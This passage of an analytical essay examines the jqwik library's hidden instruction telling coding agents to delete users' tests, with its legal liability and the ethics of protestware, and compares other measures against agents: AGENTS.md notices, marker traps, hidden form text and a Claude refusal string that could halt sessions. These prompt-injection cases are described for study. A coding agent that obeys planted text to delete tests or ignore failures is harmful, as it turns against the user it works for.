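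German law also exempts people from punishment for an attempt if they voluntarily prevent its completion or seriously try to. The release of version 1.10.1 and the advice not to use 1.10.0 could be relevant, though a prosecutor might argue that Link acted only after Batllet had exposed the message.

Practical obstacles make a prosecution unlikely. In cases of data alteration or computer sabotage, German prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, unless they find a special public interest. The victim must file it within three months of learning of the act and who was responsible. In the United States, the maximum sentence for the completed offence is generally one year unless there are aggravating factors, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more computers. Restoring a few deleted tests from Git would cost far less than $5,000.

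The revised message in 1.10.1 would be even harder to prosecute because it contains no instruction to delete data. A prosecutor might try to argue that telling agents to ignore test results makes data unreliable.

### What can an "as is" licence exclude?

Open-source licences usually provide software "as is", without any promise that it works. jqwik uses the Eclipse Public License 2.0, according to Cloudsmith's *net.jqwik:jqwik*. That licence disclaims warranties and liability only as far as applicable law permits.

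Such a clause is reasonable protection for volunteers. If a bug in jqwik made it miss an error in a user's program, the user could hardly expect Link to pay for the consequences. Legal scholars have generally been wary of making open-source developers liable for defects like this.

A licence's liability disclaimer generally doesn't protect someone who causes harm deliberately. Under section 276 of the German Civil Code, nobody can be released in advance from liability for intentional wrongdoing. American law varies by state, but courts generally don't enforce clauses that excuse intentional harm, and many refuse to excuse gross negligence. A licence also can't bar a criminal prosecution, since the state is not a party to it.

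A victim could therefore sue despite the licence. Ohm notes in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that the CFAA provides for civil as well as criminal liability. The claimant normally needs at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The Act excludes claims about negligently designed software, which would protect the author of an ordinary bug but not someone who intended the damage. German law allows claims for intentional harm without that minimum. In either country, the claimant would have to prove that an agent obeyed the message and show the amount of the loss.

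Registries have protected themselves more thoroughly. Sonatype limits its liability to $100 and disclaims responsibility for "destructive code". npm limits its liability to $50 but acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow all such limits. Sonatype's publishers also accept full responsibility for their packages and agree to cover Sonatype's losses from any claims, so if a user sued Sonatype over a trap on Maven Central, the maintainer could have to pay.

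The company that sells the agent is another possible defendant. Its customers pay for a tool that is supposed to follow their instructions, and the tool would have followed a stranger's. Snyk asks whether vendors are liable in that situation but doesn't answer. Liability would depend partly on the vendor's contract and on how well the vendor had warned customers about prompt injection.

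## Can a project turn agents away without damaging anyone's work?

Link wanted people to stop using coding agents with jqwik entirely. The maintainers described below mostly object more narrowly to strangers sending them code and bug reports that no person has checked. A project can refuse those without harming anybody, because it never has to accept a contribution. It has much less control over agents that merely use its software, since they run on other people's computers.

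### Policies and visible notices

The mildest measure is a written rule for contributors. The developers of the data tool Meltano welcome code written with agents, but their *Agentic Coding* warns that they will close any pull request whose author does not seem to have reviewed, understood and tested it. Scientific Python offers projects sample policies of varying strictness. One of the stricter ones, meant for projects with little time for reviews, bars autonomous agents and unsolicited AI-generated pull requests but still lets contributors use AI to translate text or correct grammar.

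The developers of the database SQLite refuse code written by agents but accept agents' bug reports if they include a test case that reproduces the problem. They set out this policy in an AGENTS.md file added in May 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes in *sqlite AGENTS.md*. A contributor can attach a patch to demonstrate a fix, but SQLite's developers write the final code themselves. SQLite already required an agreement or legal paperwork before accepting anyone's pull request, so the rule changed little for human contributors.

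Other maintainers address the agent directly. The *no-agents.md* project (2025) offers an AGENTS.md file that maintainers can copy into their repositories to tell agents they are unwelcome. In January 2026 its developers added a separate file for Claude, complaining that Claude's makers do not respect the AGENTS.md convention. They don't expect every agent to comply, but they hope the file helps and add that using it "feels good".

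An agent that obeys such a file stops work, and its user loses only the agent's help. The user can also read the file and delete it from their own copy. If an agent ignores the file, it keeps working.

Some agents respond to polite requests. According to *Prompt Injecting Contributing.md*, one maintainer added a line to a project's contribution guide asking AI agents to label their pull requests, and concluded that bots had written 50% to 70% of the pull requests the project received. The figure comes from a single project and can't measure what share of agents comply, because pull requests from agents that ignored the request may have looked like human ones.

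### Requests hidden in forms

Some projects hide their requests to agents in the forms that contributors fill in. Nakibly and Babo, in their census of hidden text on GitHub, sorted the 313 defensive texts they found in new issues and pull requests from June to September 2026:

- 56% told agents to keep off the human's part of a form. The OpenHands projects, for instance, reserve a section in which a person vouches for having tested the change.
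- About 32% asked agents to identify themselves. One project asks for the names of the tool and the model, and in the pull request the researchers examined, the agent supplied them.
- 4%, or about 13 texts, were traps that exposed agents, such as an instruction to add three robot emojis to the title.

The rest set other limits on what an agent could change or submit. Three projects (OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa) wrote 69% of the texts, so the percentages reflect their habits more than those of GitHub as a whole. All three publish their policies on AI-assisted contributions, so a person can find the rules without reading hidden text.

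### Licence clauses against AI

A licence clause is more coercive than a request, because anyone who breaks it may face a legal claim. But a project that adds a clause against AI probably stops being open source in the usual sense. Under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition, a licence can't restrict the use of a program in "a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research.

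A ban on using the software to develop AI would plainly break that rule. A ban on coding agents is less clear, since a maintainer could argue that an agent is a tool and that people in every field can still use the software without one. But the definition also requires licences to be technology-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on one kind of tool.

Losing open-source status has practical consequences. The Linux distribution Debian treats the JSON licence as non-free because it requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", a condition few people would object to. Companies that allow only approved open-source licences would have the same reason to avoid a library with an anti-AI clause, even if they use no agents.

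Rules on contributions don't raise this problem, because the definition covers what people may do with software they receive and doesn't require maintainers to accept anybody's changes.

jqwik's "Anti-AI Usage Clause" is in its user guide and not in its open-source licence, so it is probably a request rather than a legal condition. Even a binding clause would be hard to enforce, because a maintainer can't see who is running an agent on a private computer. The user might not know about the clause either, if the agent had installed the package as a dependency of something else.

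### Marker traps

A marker trap only makes an agent reveal that it wrote or handled a contribution, while a destructive trap, such as jqwik's original message, is meant to delete, damage or leak something.

NetworkManager, which manages network connections on many Linux computers, has a marker trap in its AGENTS.md. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a maintainer, Josephine Pfeiffer, added a rule that bots must include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in any commit message, description of a proposed change or reply to a reviewer that they write. The word has almost no other use in a discussion of networking, so the project's automated checks can search for it.

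The developers of systemd, the service manager in most major Linux distributions, chose a different marker. According to Churchill, they use AGENTS.md to tell any agent that changes source code to put a note at the top of the README, asking the reader to delete it to confirm they have reviewed the change. If a pull request still contains the note, its author probably did not look at it closely. The marker is part of version 262, released on 22 September 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, says the marker is meant to identify AI-generated code that nobody has properly reviewed. In systemd's *AGENTS.md* for version 260.1, the developers had already asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, so the note adds a check to an existing rule.

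Neither project bans AI. People who read what their agent has written will notice a strange word or an extra line in the README and can remove it, so both markers mainly catch people who submit work without reading it.

They will also miss some of those people. An agent that doesn't load AGENTS.md, or that ignores the rule, leaves no marker. Churchill argues that such an agent gains nothing, because its user has still broken the rule that contributors must understand their code. But the maintainers can't see that breach, which the marker was meant to reveal. Churchill gives no figures for how many submissions either marker has caught.

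The harm to users is small but not always zero. Someone who uses an agent to adapt systemd for private use may also get the extra line, though they can delete it in seconds. NetworkManager's marker is harder for a newcomer to anticipate. In late August 2026, the project's guide for human contributors, *Guidelines for Contributing*, had no rule on AI, so someone who read only that guide would not have expected an automated check for AI-written text.

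How a project treats the people it catches matters more than the marker itself. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, has also planted instructions for agents, and contributors whose agents follow them can be banned. A contributor can correct and resubmit a rejected pull request, but only the maintainers can lift a ban. In a Drupal discussion of AI policy, one participant argued that shaming people makes them hide their AI use, leave or lash out. If that is right, banning everyone whose agent leaves a marker will lead other contributors to hide their AI use.

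Some developers dislike markers even when they carry no penalty. In *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), a discussion among Bitcoin Core developers, one compared language models to other programming tools and thought it odd to single them out for credit. That developer suggested that the real problem might be people submitting mostly generated code without tailoring it to the project. Another called a marker a clever idea but agreed that it was not a good one.

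### Do markers depend on a weakness that attackers exploit?

Churchill points out that marker traps work because agents obey a repository's instruction file, and that an attacker can use the same obedience to make an agent leak a key. Liu and colleagues' experiments with planted rule files support this, although they tested models from 2025. If the companies that make agents teach them to distrust files written by strangers, markers will become less effective. A project that depends on markers therefore benefits from obedience that makes agents less safe.

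Still, a project can reasonably use its AGENTS.md to ask agents to label their contributions. jqwik's original message, which appeared among test results, was an instruction to do something that hardly any user would want. An agent can follow one without following the other. Churchill recommends letting agents follow harmless guidance from other people's repositories, and leave markers in place, while software outside the model decides what the agents are permitted to do.

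Maintainers reply that unreviewed submissions take up time they don't have. According to NetworkManager's guide, the project's small team struggles with the number of reported issues and leaves many bugs unfixed. *AI Slop Is Wasting Open Source Developers' Time* (Donaldson, 2026) describes an extreme example from the Linux kernel. Apparently nobody used a driver called vme_user, but people kept pointing language models at it and reporting supposed security holes. In late November 2026 the kernel's developers removed the driver, nearly 9,000 lines of code and documentation.

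Donaldson's article is an opinion piece, but the imbalance it describes is real. A person can generate a report in minutes, and a maintainer may need hours to find out that it is wrong, which justifies some kind of filter. The argument for using a marker instead of a declaration is that a careless contributor or an agent can easily tick a box marked "I have reviewed this code", whereas a leftover marker is evidence that nobody reviewed it.

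### The refusal string

Until 2026, a website or repository could stop Claude without giving it any instructions by including a string of characters, documented by Anthropic, that made Claude refuse to continue. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string was meant to let developers reliably test whether their programs could cope when Anthropic's safety classifiers cut Claude off in the middle of an answer. It also worked when Claude read it in a web page, a file or a tool's output.

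The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added the string to every page of his blog. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat stopped with a message that safety filters had flagged the chat. A reader asked whether the string would also make Claude refuse to work with code repositories. Aphyr thought it would and was inclined to try it.

The string deleted nothing, but it was more coercive than a marker, which lets the agent finish its job. The string ended the session, and the refusals continued until somebody cleared it from the conversation. An agent working unattended could have left a job half done. The string also stopped agents whether the user was a spammer or a reader who wanted a summary, and it had no effect on other companies' models.

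Frichette warns that an attacker could have used the same technique to disable any service that ran on Claude, including one that sorts bug reports or enforces a site's rules, and he links to a report of malware that used it. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. The fix protected those services, but it also removed a method maintainers could use against Claude even when it would have ignored a written request.

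### Checks that don't need the agent's cooperation

A project can also judge submissions without relying on anything the agent has read. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, published in August 2026, argues that documentation alone doesn't work, because agents read only the instructions in the directory where they are working. Using AutoGPT as its example, it recommends requiring a completed form, enough automated tests, and a signed contributor agreement, which serves as a check for a human. If these requirements aren't enough, a project can switch off pull requests entirely.

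Many projects had such requirements before agents arrived. systemd's *CONTRIBUTING.md* warns that reviewers won't look at a pull request if the build or the unit tests fail. This filters out broken code, whoever wrote it, but not code that passes the tests and that nobody wants to maintain. Current agents are good at passing tests. Human contributors have to meet the same requirements, and an honest beginner may find them harder than an agent does.

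The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Can a person see it? | Who bears the cost? | Can the effect be undone? | Does it work on agents that ignore instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution policy | Yes | Maintainers, who have to enforce it | Yes, by revising and resubmitting | Only when a maintainer notices |
| Notice in AGENTS.md | Yes, if they open the file | The agent's user, who loses its help | Yes, by deleting the file | No |
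| Licence clause | Yes, if they read the licence | Every user who has to comply | Yes, by changing library | In principle, because it binds the person |
| Marker trap | In AGENTS.md, yes; in a form's hidden text, no | Contributors who didn't check their work | Yes, unless it leads to a ban | No |
| Refusal string, before the patch | Perhaps, but few would recognise it | Anyone using Claude | Usually, by starting a new session | Yes, but only on Claude |
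| Required tests and agreements | Yes | All contributors | Yes, by meeting the requirement | Yes |

For contributions, required tests and agreements do best on these four points, but they make extra work for everyone. Markers make less work for honest contributors and can supplement those requirements, provided the project announces them and rejects the submission instead of banning the contributor.

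Neither would have given Link what he wanted, because an agent that runs jqwik on somebody's private project submits nothing for him to check or reject. He could make jqwik print a visible request not to use it with agents and leave the decision to the user. The revised message in version 1.10.1 comes close, but it also orders agents to ignore the test results. If Link considered a request too weak, he could release future versions under a more restrictive licence, but people could keep using the existing versions under the old one, with or without agents.

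## Is booby-trapping coding agents defensible protest or an attack?

Link told coding agents to delete work, when he could have asked people not to use jqwik with agents and left the decision to them. Nobody has documented any damage, so the main moral questions are whether his reasons entitled him to put other people's tests at risk and whether it matters if he thought the risk was slight.

### The case for the trap

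According to TechSpot, Link argued in a long essay in November 2025 that generative AI's energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and dubious handling of intellectual property outweigh its benefits. Somebody who believes this has reason to worry about complicity. Whenever an agent checked its work with jqwik, Link was helping with something he considered wrong, and he could not refuse under his licence. By calling the trap "openly communicated resistance", he claimed a right to resist and credit for doing so openly. He also treated the line as more of a gesture than an attack. In the GitHub discussion he compared it to telling somebody to get lost, in cruder words, and he later stressed that there was no evidence it had worked.

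Thom Holwerda, who wrote the OSNews article, blames users who let an AI add other people's code to a project without knowing what the code does. One of his readers blames the tools, which can interpret stray output unpredictably. The case for blaming users and tools has merit, because a sentence in a test report can't delete anything by itself. It becomes dangerous only when a company has sold a product that may treat the sentence as an instruction and a user has let that product delete files. The company and the user could both have known about prompt injection, and either could have limited the damage, whereas Link controlled only the sentence.

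Others think people who use free software have no standing to complain. In *He who does not code, neither shall he eat*, CELPHASE (2026) writes that the social contract between open-source contributors and users broke down long ago, that AI has destroyed what was left of it, and that some maintainers now write software for their peers rather than for everyone. jqwik's users got it for free, under a licence that guarantees them nothing. An OSNews reader went further and compared the trap to repossession, arguing that it would destroy only work that relied on Link's code in a way he hadn't approved.

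Earlier protestware set off similar arguments. Fan and colleagues classified posts about colors and es5-ext and found that 19% made a moral point, 15% appealed to the philosophy of open source and 8% raised a legal issue. The other 58% did none of these.

### The case against it

Ars Technica reports that Batllet did not object to maintainers such as Link excluding agents, or to testing whether agents respect the exclusion. The complaint was that the developer would bear the loss, since an agent loses nothing when it deletes a test and the company that made it still collects the subscription fee. The anonymous writer behind Herm-an's Workshop, who also dislikes AI-generated code, calls the line a booby trap and argues that guerrilla methods work only if the enemy feels the pain, and the AI companies don't know that jqwik exists.

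Holwerda's argument shows that users and AI companies share the responsibility, but it doesn't excuse Link. Leaving a door unlocked is careless, but that is no defence for a burglar. Holwerda also sets a standard that hardly any programmer meets, with or without an agent, because a single Java project can bring in more than a hundred packages.

Link owed his non-paying users no new features, support or repairs, but that didn't entitle him to harm them on purpose. A Hacker News commenter similarly argues that if the licence's no-warranty clause excuses this trap, it also excuses an author who deliberately distributes ordinary malware.

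The comparison with repossession fails too. A lender takes back its own property from a borrower who has broken an agreement. jqwik's licence doesn't prohibit using it with agents, as OSNews readers pointed out, so these users had broken no agreement. The trap also went beyond Link's own code to tests that users had written, which is partly why HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, told reporters that it "just seems mean".

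Moore's other complaint was that Link hid the message. Link wrote in his documentation that he erased it from terminals to spare human readers, and he later wrote that he personally did not want to see the line, according to The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests*. (No documented case supports that title.) Both reasons may be sincere, but the people looking at the terminal most needed to see the message because their work was at risk. Batllet described the message as "visible to some readers and not others by design" and gave this as a reason for no longer trusting the library.

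The remaining defence, that the line was only a gesture nobody expected to work, fails because anyone who writes an order to delete files can foresee that files might be deleted. Not expecting harm is a good excuse only for somebody who couldn't have foreseen it. Link could reasonably have expected any particular agent to refuse, but he published the line to everyone who installed the update. If 1,000 agents read it and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey is about 63%. Nobody knows the real figures, and Link had no way of knowing them either.

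More charitably, Link may have expected agents to refuse the order and report it, as Claude Code did, so that their users would find out what he thought of them. The harmless wording Batllet suggested would have achieved that without risking anyone's tests.

### Was it civil disobedience?

The best-known account of when people may break the law for a cause is by the American philosopher John Rawls. He defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or a government policy. According to the reference entry *Civil disobedience* (2015), he also expected protesters to give fair notice and accept the legal consequences.

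Link's trap doesn't quite fit this definition. It is unclear whether he broke any law, and he was opposing a technology and its users, not a government. Rawls's conditions are still useful because they describe how a protester can defy other people while still treating them with respect.

Link easily passes on conscience. He had published his reasons months earlier, and he stood to lose users and gain nothing.

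Publicity is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* lists five things publicity can mean: acting openly, not acting anonymously, warning people in advance, taking responsibility, and appealing to principles the public shares. Link acted under his own name and took responsibility. He was open in the source code, but not where users would normally look, and he gave no clear warning that jqwik contained instructions for agents to delete things.

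Some philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin, reject the requirement of advance warning because it lets the authorities stop a protest before it starts. That argument doesn't help Link, because a warned user would have stopped running agents with jqwik or stopped using jqwik, and Link would have been content with either.

Link also didn't appeal to anyone's principles in the message. Link didn't mention energy or misinformation, and addressed the message to a machine. The maintainer of es5-ext had at least addressed his call for peace to people, who could consider it.

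On non-violence, Rawls was mainly concerned with physical injury, which deleted tests don't cause. Many philosophers count all property damage as violence, but some accept minor damage that clearly relates to the message, as when pacifists hammer the nose cones of warheads they oppose. But Link's line didn't distinguish tests that an agent had generated, which he might have opposed, from tests that a person had carefully written.

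Marcou (2021), in *Violence, communication, and civil disobedience*, defines violence as force used with the intention of causing harm or with recklessness about causing it. A printed sentence is hardly force, so the jqwik line probably falls outside this definition. But because the definition includes recklessness, it shows why a protester can't escape blame merely by saying that harm was possible but not intended.

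Link does better on accepting the consequences. He told his critics to go ahead and sue him. He later consulted a lawyer, but a person can accept a court's authority and still want a good defence. The threats he received weren't legal consequences, and no theory of civil disobedience requires anyone to put up with them.

Failing some of Rawls's conditions doesn't make an act wrong. In *A Duty to Resist*, the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that covert, violent, evasive or offensive lawbreaking can sometimes be a justified response to injustice, and even a duty. Her examples include leaking classified information and illegally helping undocumented migrants. She adds that acting on principle is not enough by itself.

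Secrecy has an obvious purpose in those examples. A leaker who announced the plan would never get the documents out, and anyone who revealed a migrant's hiding place would expose the migrant. But erasing jqwik's message from terminals protected nobody. Link could use Delmas's argument against critics who think hidden protest is always wrong, but he would still need to justify hiding this one.

### Was it self-defence?

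Philosophers usually allow a person to use defensive force only if it is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and if it falls on somebody who is responsible for that threat. Force is necessary if no less harmful option would have worked as well.

It is unclear what the trap defended. Unlike maintainers who receive large numbers of AI-generated bug reports, Link loses nothing and has nothing to review when an agent runs jqwik on a stranger's computer. He was worried about harm to society and the environment, but deleting someone's tests does not reduce that harm, and the user might well ask the agent to write them again, which would use more electricity.

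It is also hard to argue both that the line was self-defence and that it was never going to work. Link had no protection to gain from a line he expected agents to refuse, and if he expected them to obey it, he meant them to destroy people's tests.

Some philosophers offer a way out of this dilemma. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argues that a victim who fights back without any hope of success expresses her honour rather than defends it, and Edmund Tweedy Flanigan sees futile resistance as a protest against the wrong. Link's line makes more sense as a defiant gesture than as protection. But these philosophers are discussing harm to the wrongdoer, and Link could have expressed the same defiance in a visible sentence that endangered nobody.

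jqwik's developer had less harmful options than the trap. He could have released future versions under a more restrictive licence, or stopped developing the library and explained why. Neither would have kept every agent away, but the trap didn't do that either.

Whether the trap was proportionate depends on what users stood to lose. Most would have lost a few seconds restoring files from Git, but someone with unsaved changes could have lost days of work. Batllet put the range of outcomes at "inconvenient to severe". A serious threat might justify that risk, but the trap averted no identifiable harm to Link, so even a small expected loss was too much.

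Link's supporters have a better argument about the target. If generative AI does as much harm as he believes, the people who use agents aren't innocent bystanders, because their subscriptions help pay for it and they could stop paying. There is a similar debate about environmental sabotage. The philosophers Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim argue that damaging a polluting company's projects can be fairer than blocking a road, because a roadblock mostly burdens people who can't change climate policy. The writer Andreas Malm defends letting the air out of SUV tyres, partly because affluent drivers can pressure politicians.

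By Lai and Lim's reasoning, the trap is more like a roadblock than sabotage of a polluter, because AI companies would hardly notice it. Malm's reasoning is more favourable to Link, because agent users choose their tools. But one user contributes very little to the harm, which could justify only a tiny burden, and some of the people at risk had contributed nothing. For example, an agent could have deleted tests written by a colleague who had never used one.

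### What is different about a booby trap?

A person guarding a house can see who is coming in and decide not to shoot. Courts have had to consider cases where a device was used in place of a guard. Several involve spring guns, which fire when somebody disturbs a wire or opens a door, and the courts' reasoning is as much moral as legal.

In the English case *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a man set a spring gun in his walled garden to protect his tulips, and it shot a youth who had climbed in to fetch a neighbour's stray peahen. The court held the owner liable. He had put up no warning sign because he wanted to catch a thief. Eight years earlier, in *Ilott v Wilkes*, a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood failed to win damages. In *Katko v Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple whose shotgun trap wounded a man stealing old jars from their empty farmhouse.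 The owners had no right to shoot him in person merely to protect the jars, so they had no right to do it with a trap.

Deleting tests is less serious than a gunshot wound, and the severity of the harm mattered in *Katko* because the law values human safety above property. But the point that a device gives its owner no right to do what he couldn't do in person applies to smaller harms too. Link would have had no right to delete tests on a stranger's computer himself just because the stranger was running an agent, and it is hard to see how he could acquire that right by having the agent delete them.

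The two English cases show that notice matters because it lets people stay away and is evidence of what the owner wants. An owner who hides the gun instead of putting up a sign wants to hit thieves rather than deter them. Saboteurs can give notice too. In 1983, members of the radical environmental group Earth First! drove metal stakes into trees in Oregon to make them dangerous to saw. They announced what they had done and marked some of the trees with yellow ribbons, so that loggers would leave the trees alone and not get hurt. Link said that he wanted to discourage people from using agents with jqwik. To do that he needed to warn them, but he added a warning only after Batllet had found the booby trap.

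The jqwik trap was more selective than a spring gun, or than node-ipc's check of internet addresses, because it couldn't harm people who ran the tests without an agent. An agent can also refuse an order, which a spring gun can't, but it bases that refusal on the order rather than on who the user is. In Nakibly and Babo's replay of attacks from GitHub, only the smallest of the five models followed the instructions in any of them. If agents responded to jqwik's line in a similar way, the trap would have caught people who use cheap models, especially if they had no backups, and spared people who pay AI companies for their strongest models, whom Link had more reason to blame.

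### What have writers on protestware concluded?

A month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Open Source Initiative published *Open source ‘protestware’ harms Open Source*. The organisation described anti-war messages as non-violent, creative protest that can be effective, but condemned file-wiping code as indiscriminate because it harms "peacemakers as much as the warmongers". It suggested that maintainers put their messages in commit logs and share accurate news through issue trackers.

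It also predicted that sabotage would eventually damage the projects and people responsible. The record is mixed, since Miller lost a good deal of trust but node-ipc remained widely used. The moral objection is stronger than the practical one, because harming bystanders is wrong even if the maintainer suffers no consequences.

Cheong, Kula and Treude (2023), in *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware*, compare what several ethical theories imply for an imaginary volunteer called Violet, who changes her library so that it stops working in certain regions. Kant's test is whether she would be willing for everyone to act on her rule. To apply it, they imagine protestware in all 2.2 million packages then on npm, and they conclude that planting malicious code fails the test. A harmless message of solidarity might pass, and if every programmer added one, the messages might even help bring about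 change.

Kant's test also shows that a maintainer who plants a trap is free-riding on trust that other maintainers have earned. The trap catches people because they install packages without reading all the code. If every maintainer planted traps, people would stop installing code they hadn't read, and the traps would catch hardly anyone.

Cheong and colleagues find the consequences much harder to assess. Violet can't measure how much good her protest does, and she can't foresee every system that depends on her library. They allow that lasting social change could in principle outweigh a minor nuisance. The jqwik trap brought Link's essay some new readers, including one at OSNews who thought the essay was the most interesting part of the affair. A polite notice would probably have brought him fewer. But an author who endangers strangers' work to attract attention is using those strangers as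 a means of publicity. Much of the attention Link got was also hostile.

Cheong and colleagues then apply four principles from medical ethics: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and distributing benefits and burdens fairly. Maintainers have a right to decide what happens to their creations, but so do users who have built something on top of them. A protest against large corporations can also do disproportionate harm to everyone else. They don't combine these considerations into a single verdict, but they want maintainers to have better ways to air their grievances and suggest choosing a licence that sets limits in advance.

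Other commentators are stricter. Kula and Treude quote the developer Gerald Benischke, who wrote that weaponising open source to inject malware, "no matter how well intentioned, is still injecting malware".

All of these discussions predate jqwik 1.10.0, and they separate messages from destructive code. Link's message fits both categories because it was an attempt to cause destruction. Cheong and colleagues define malignant protestware as software that intentionally damages or takes control of a user's device without the user's knowledge or consent. Although jqwik itself only printed text, an agent that obeyed the message would have given Link control of part of the user's computer, which comes close to that definition.

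### Five measures, from a notice to a file wiper

The table applies the three standards to measures a maintainer might take against agents. The fourth measure is what jqwik 1.10.0 did, and "tests" there means tests that users wrote with the library.

| Measure | Rawls's conditions | Self-defence | Booby-trap reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | Meets them | Needs no defence, as it harms nobody | Not a trap |
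| Marker trap | Meets them if the project announces it | Justified against unreviewed contributions, if the penalty is mild | Acceptable, because it damages nothing |
| Instruction to stop work | Meets them if visible, though some object to coercion | Weak when the agent sends the project nothing | Acceptable with clear notice |
| Instruction to delete tests | Fails, because it damages users' work | Fails on necessity and target | Fails, and worse if hidden |
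| File wiper | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A notice is defensible under all of these standards because it leaves the decision with the user. None of them permits a file wiper in a public package, which destroys the property of people its author knows nothing about. Delmas's reasoning could justify destructive sabotage against a grave injustice, but only if it reached the people responsible, and a maintainer can't control who installs a public package.

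They disagree about marker traps because the markers are kept secret. A project that defends itself against unreviewed contributions has some reason to hide its marker, since people who know about it can remove it without reading anything else. Rawls's condition of publicity counts against hiding it. The disagreement isn't very serious as long as the worst outcome is a rejected pull request. It becomes serious when the project bans people for breaking a rule that it concealed.

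An instruction to stop work is the hardest case to judge. It destroys nothing, and it affects only people who are doing what the maintainer objects to. But it is coercive, because it is meant to override the user's request. Philosophers who think civil disobedience may persuade but not coerce would object. Martin Luther King, Jr., came to believe that non-violent protest also needed some power to coerce, and on his view a visible order to stop could be legitimate. Self-defence is only a weak justification in jqwik's case, because agents that use the library on private projects don't threaten Link. The order could also cause accidental damage if it stopped an agent halfway through a job.

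jqwik 1.10.1 goes further than that, because it also tells agents to ignore the test results. A user soon notices an agent that has stopped, but may not discover until later that an agent has ignored failed tests. Even though the message is now visible by default, the order still sets the agent against the person it is working for.

A more prominent warning would have made the instruction to delete tests less objectionable, but still not acceptable. Somebody who read the warning and ran an agent anyway would have knowingly taken a risk, like the trespasser in *Ilott v Wilkes*, but their colleagues might not have seen it. Link also had milder ways to make his point.

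### Can something be both a protest and an attack?

Snyk and a commenter on Slashdot (2022) both assume that an act can't be both a protest and an attack. Snyk calls the jqwik trap protestware and "not a real attack", but warns that hiding destructive commands from people is exactly what a malicious actor would do. The commenter called earlier destructive protestware an attack and not a protest, but added that this didn't make it invalid.

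An act can be both a protest and an attack, because "protest" describes what its author wants to express and "attack" describes what the author tries to do to other people against their will. The thieves who hijacked Nx only attacked, and the maintainer of es5-ext only protested, but Miller did both when he overwrote files to oppose a war. The intruder who planted a file-deletion order in Amazon Q also claimed to be making a point, but that didn't make the order any safer for Amazon's customers.

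jqwik 1.10.0 was both as well. Link's line was an attack by the definition in Nakibly and Babo's census, because it tried to turn other people's agents against them. It remains an attack if every agent refused, just as a failed burglary is still an attempt. Nor does it stop being a protest because it was a bad one. Link's objections to AI were sincere, and parts of his essay may well be right, but neither fact gave him a claim on other people's tests. If he removed the orders from the current version and left only the visible request not to use jqwik with agents, it would be a protest and nothing more.
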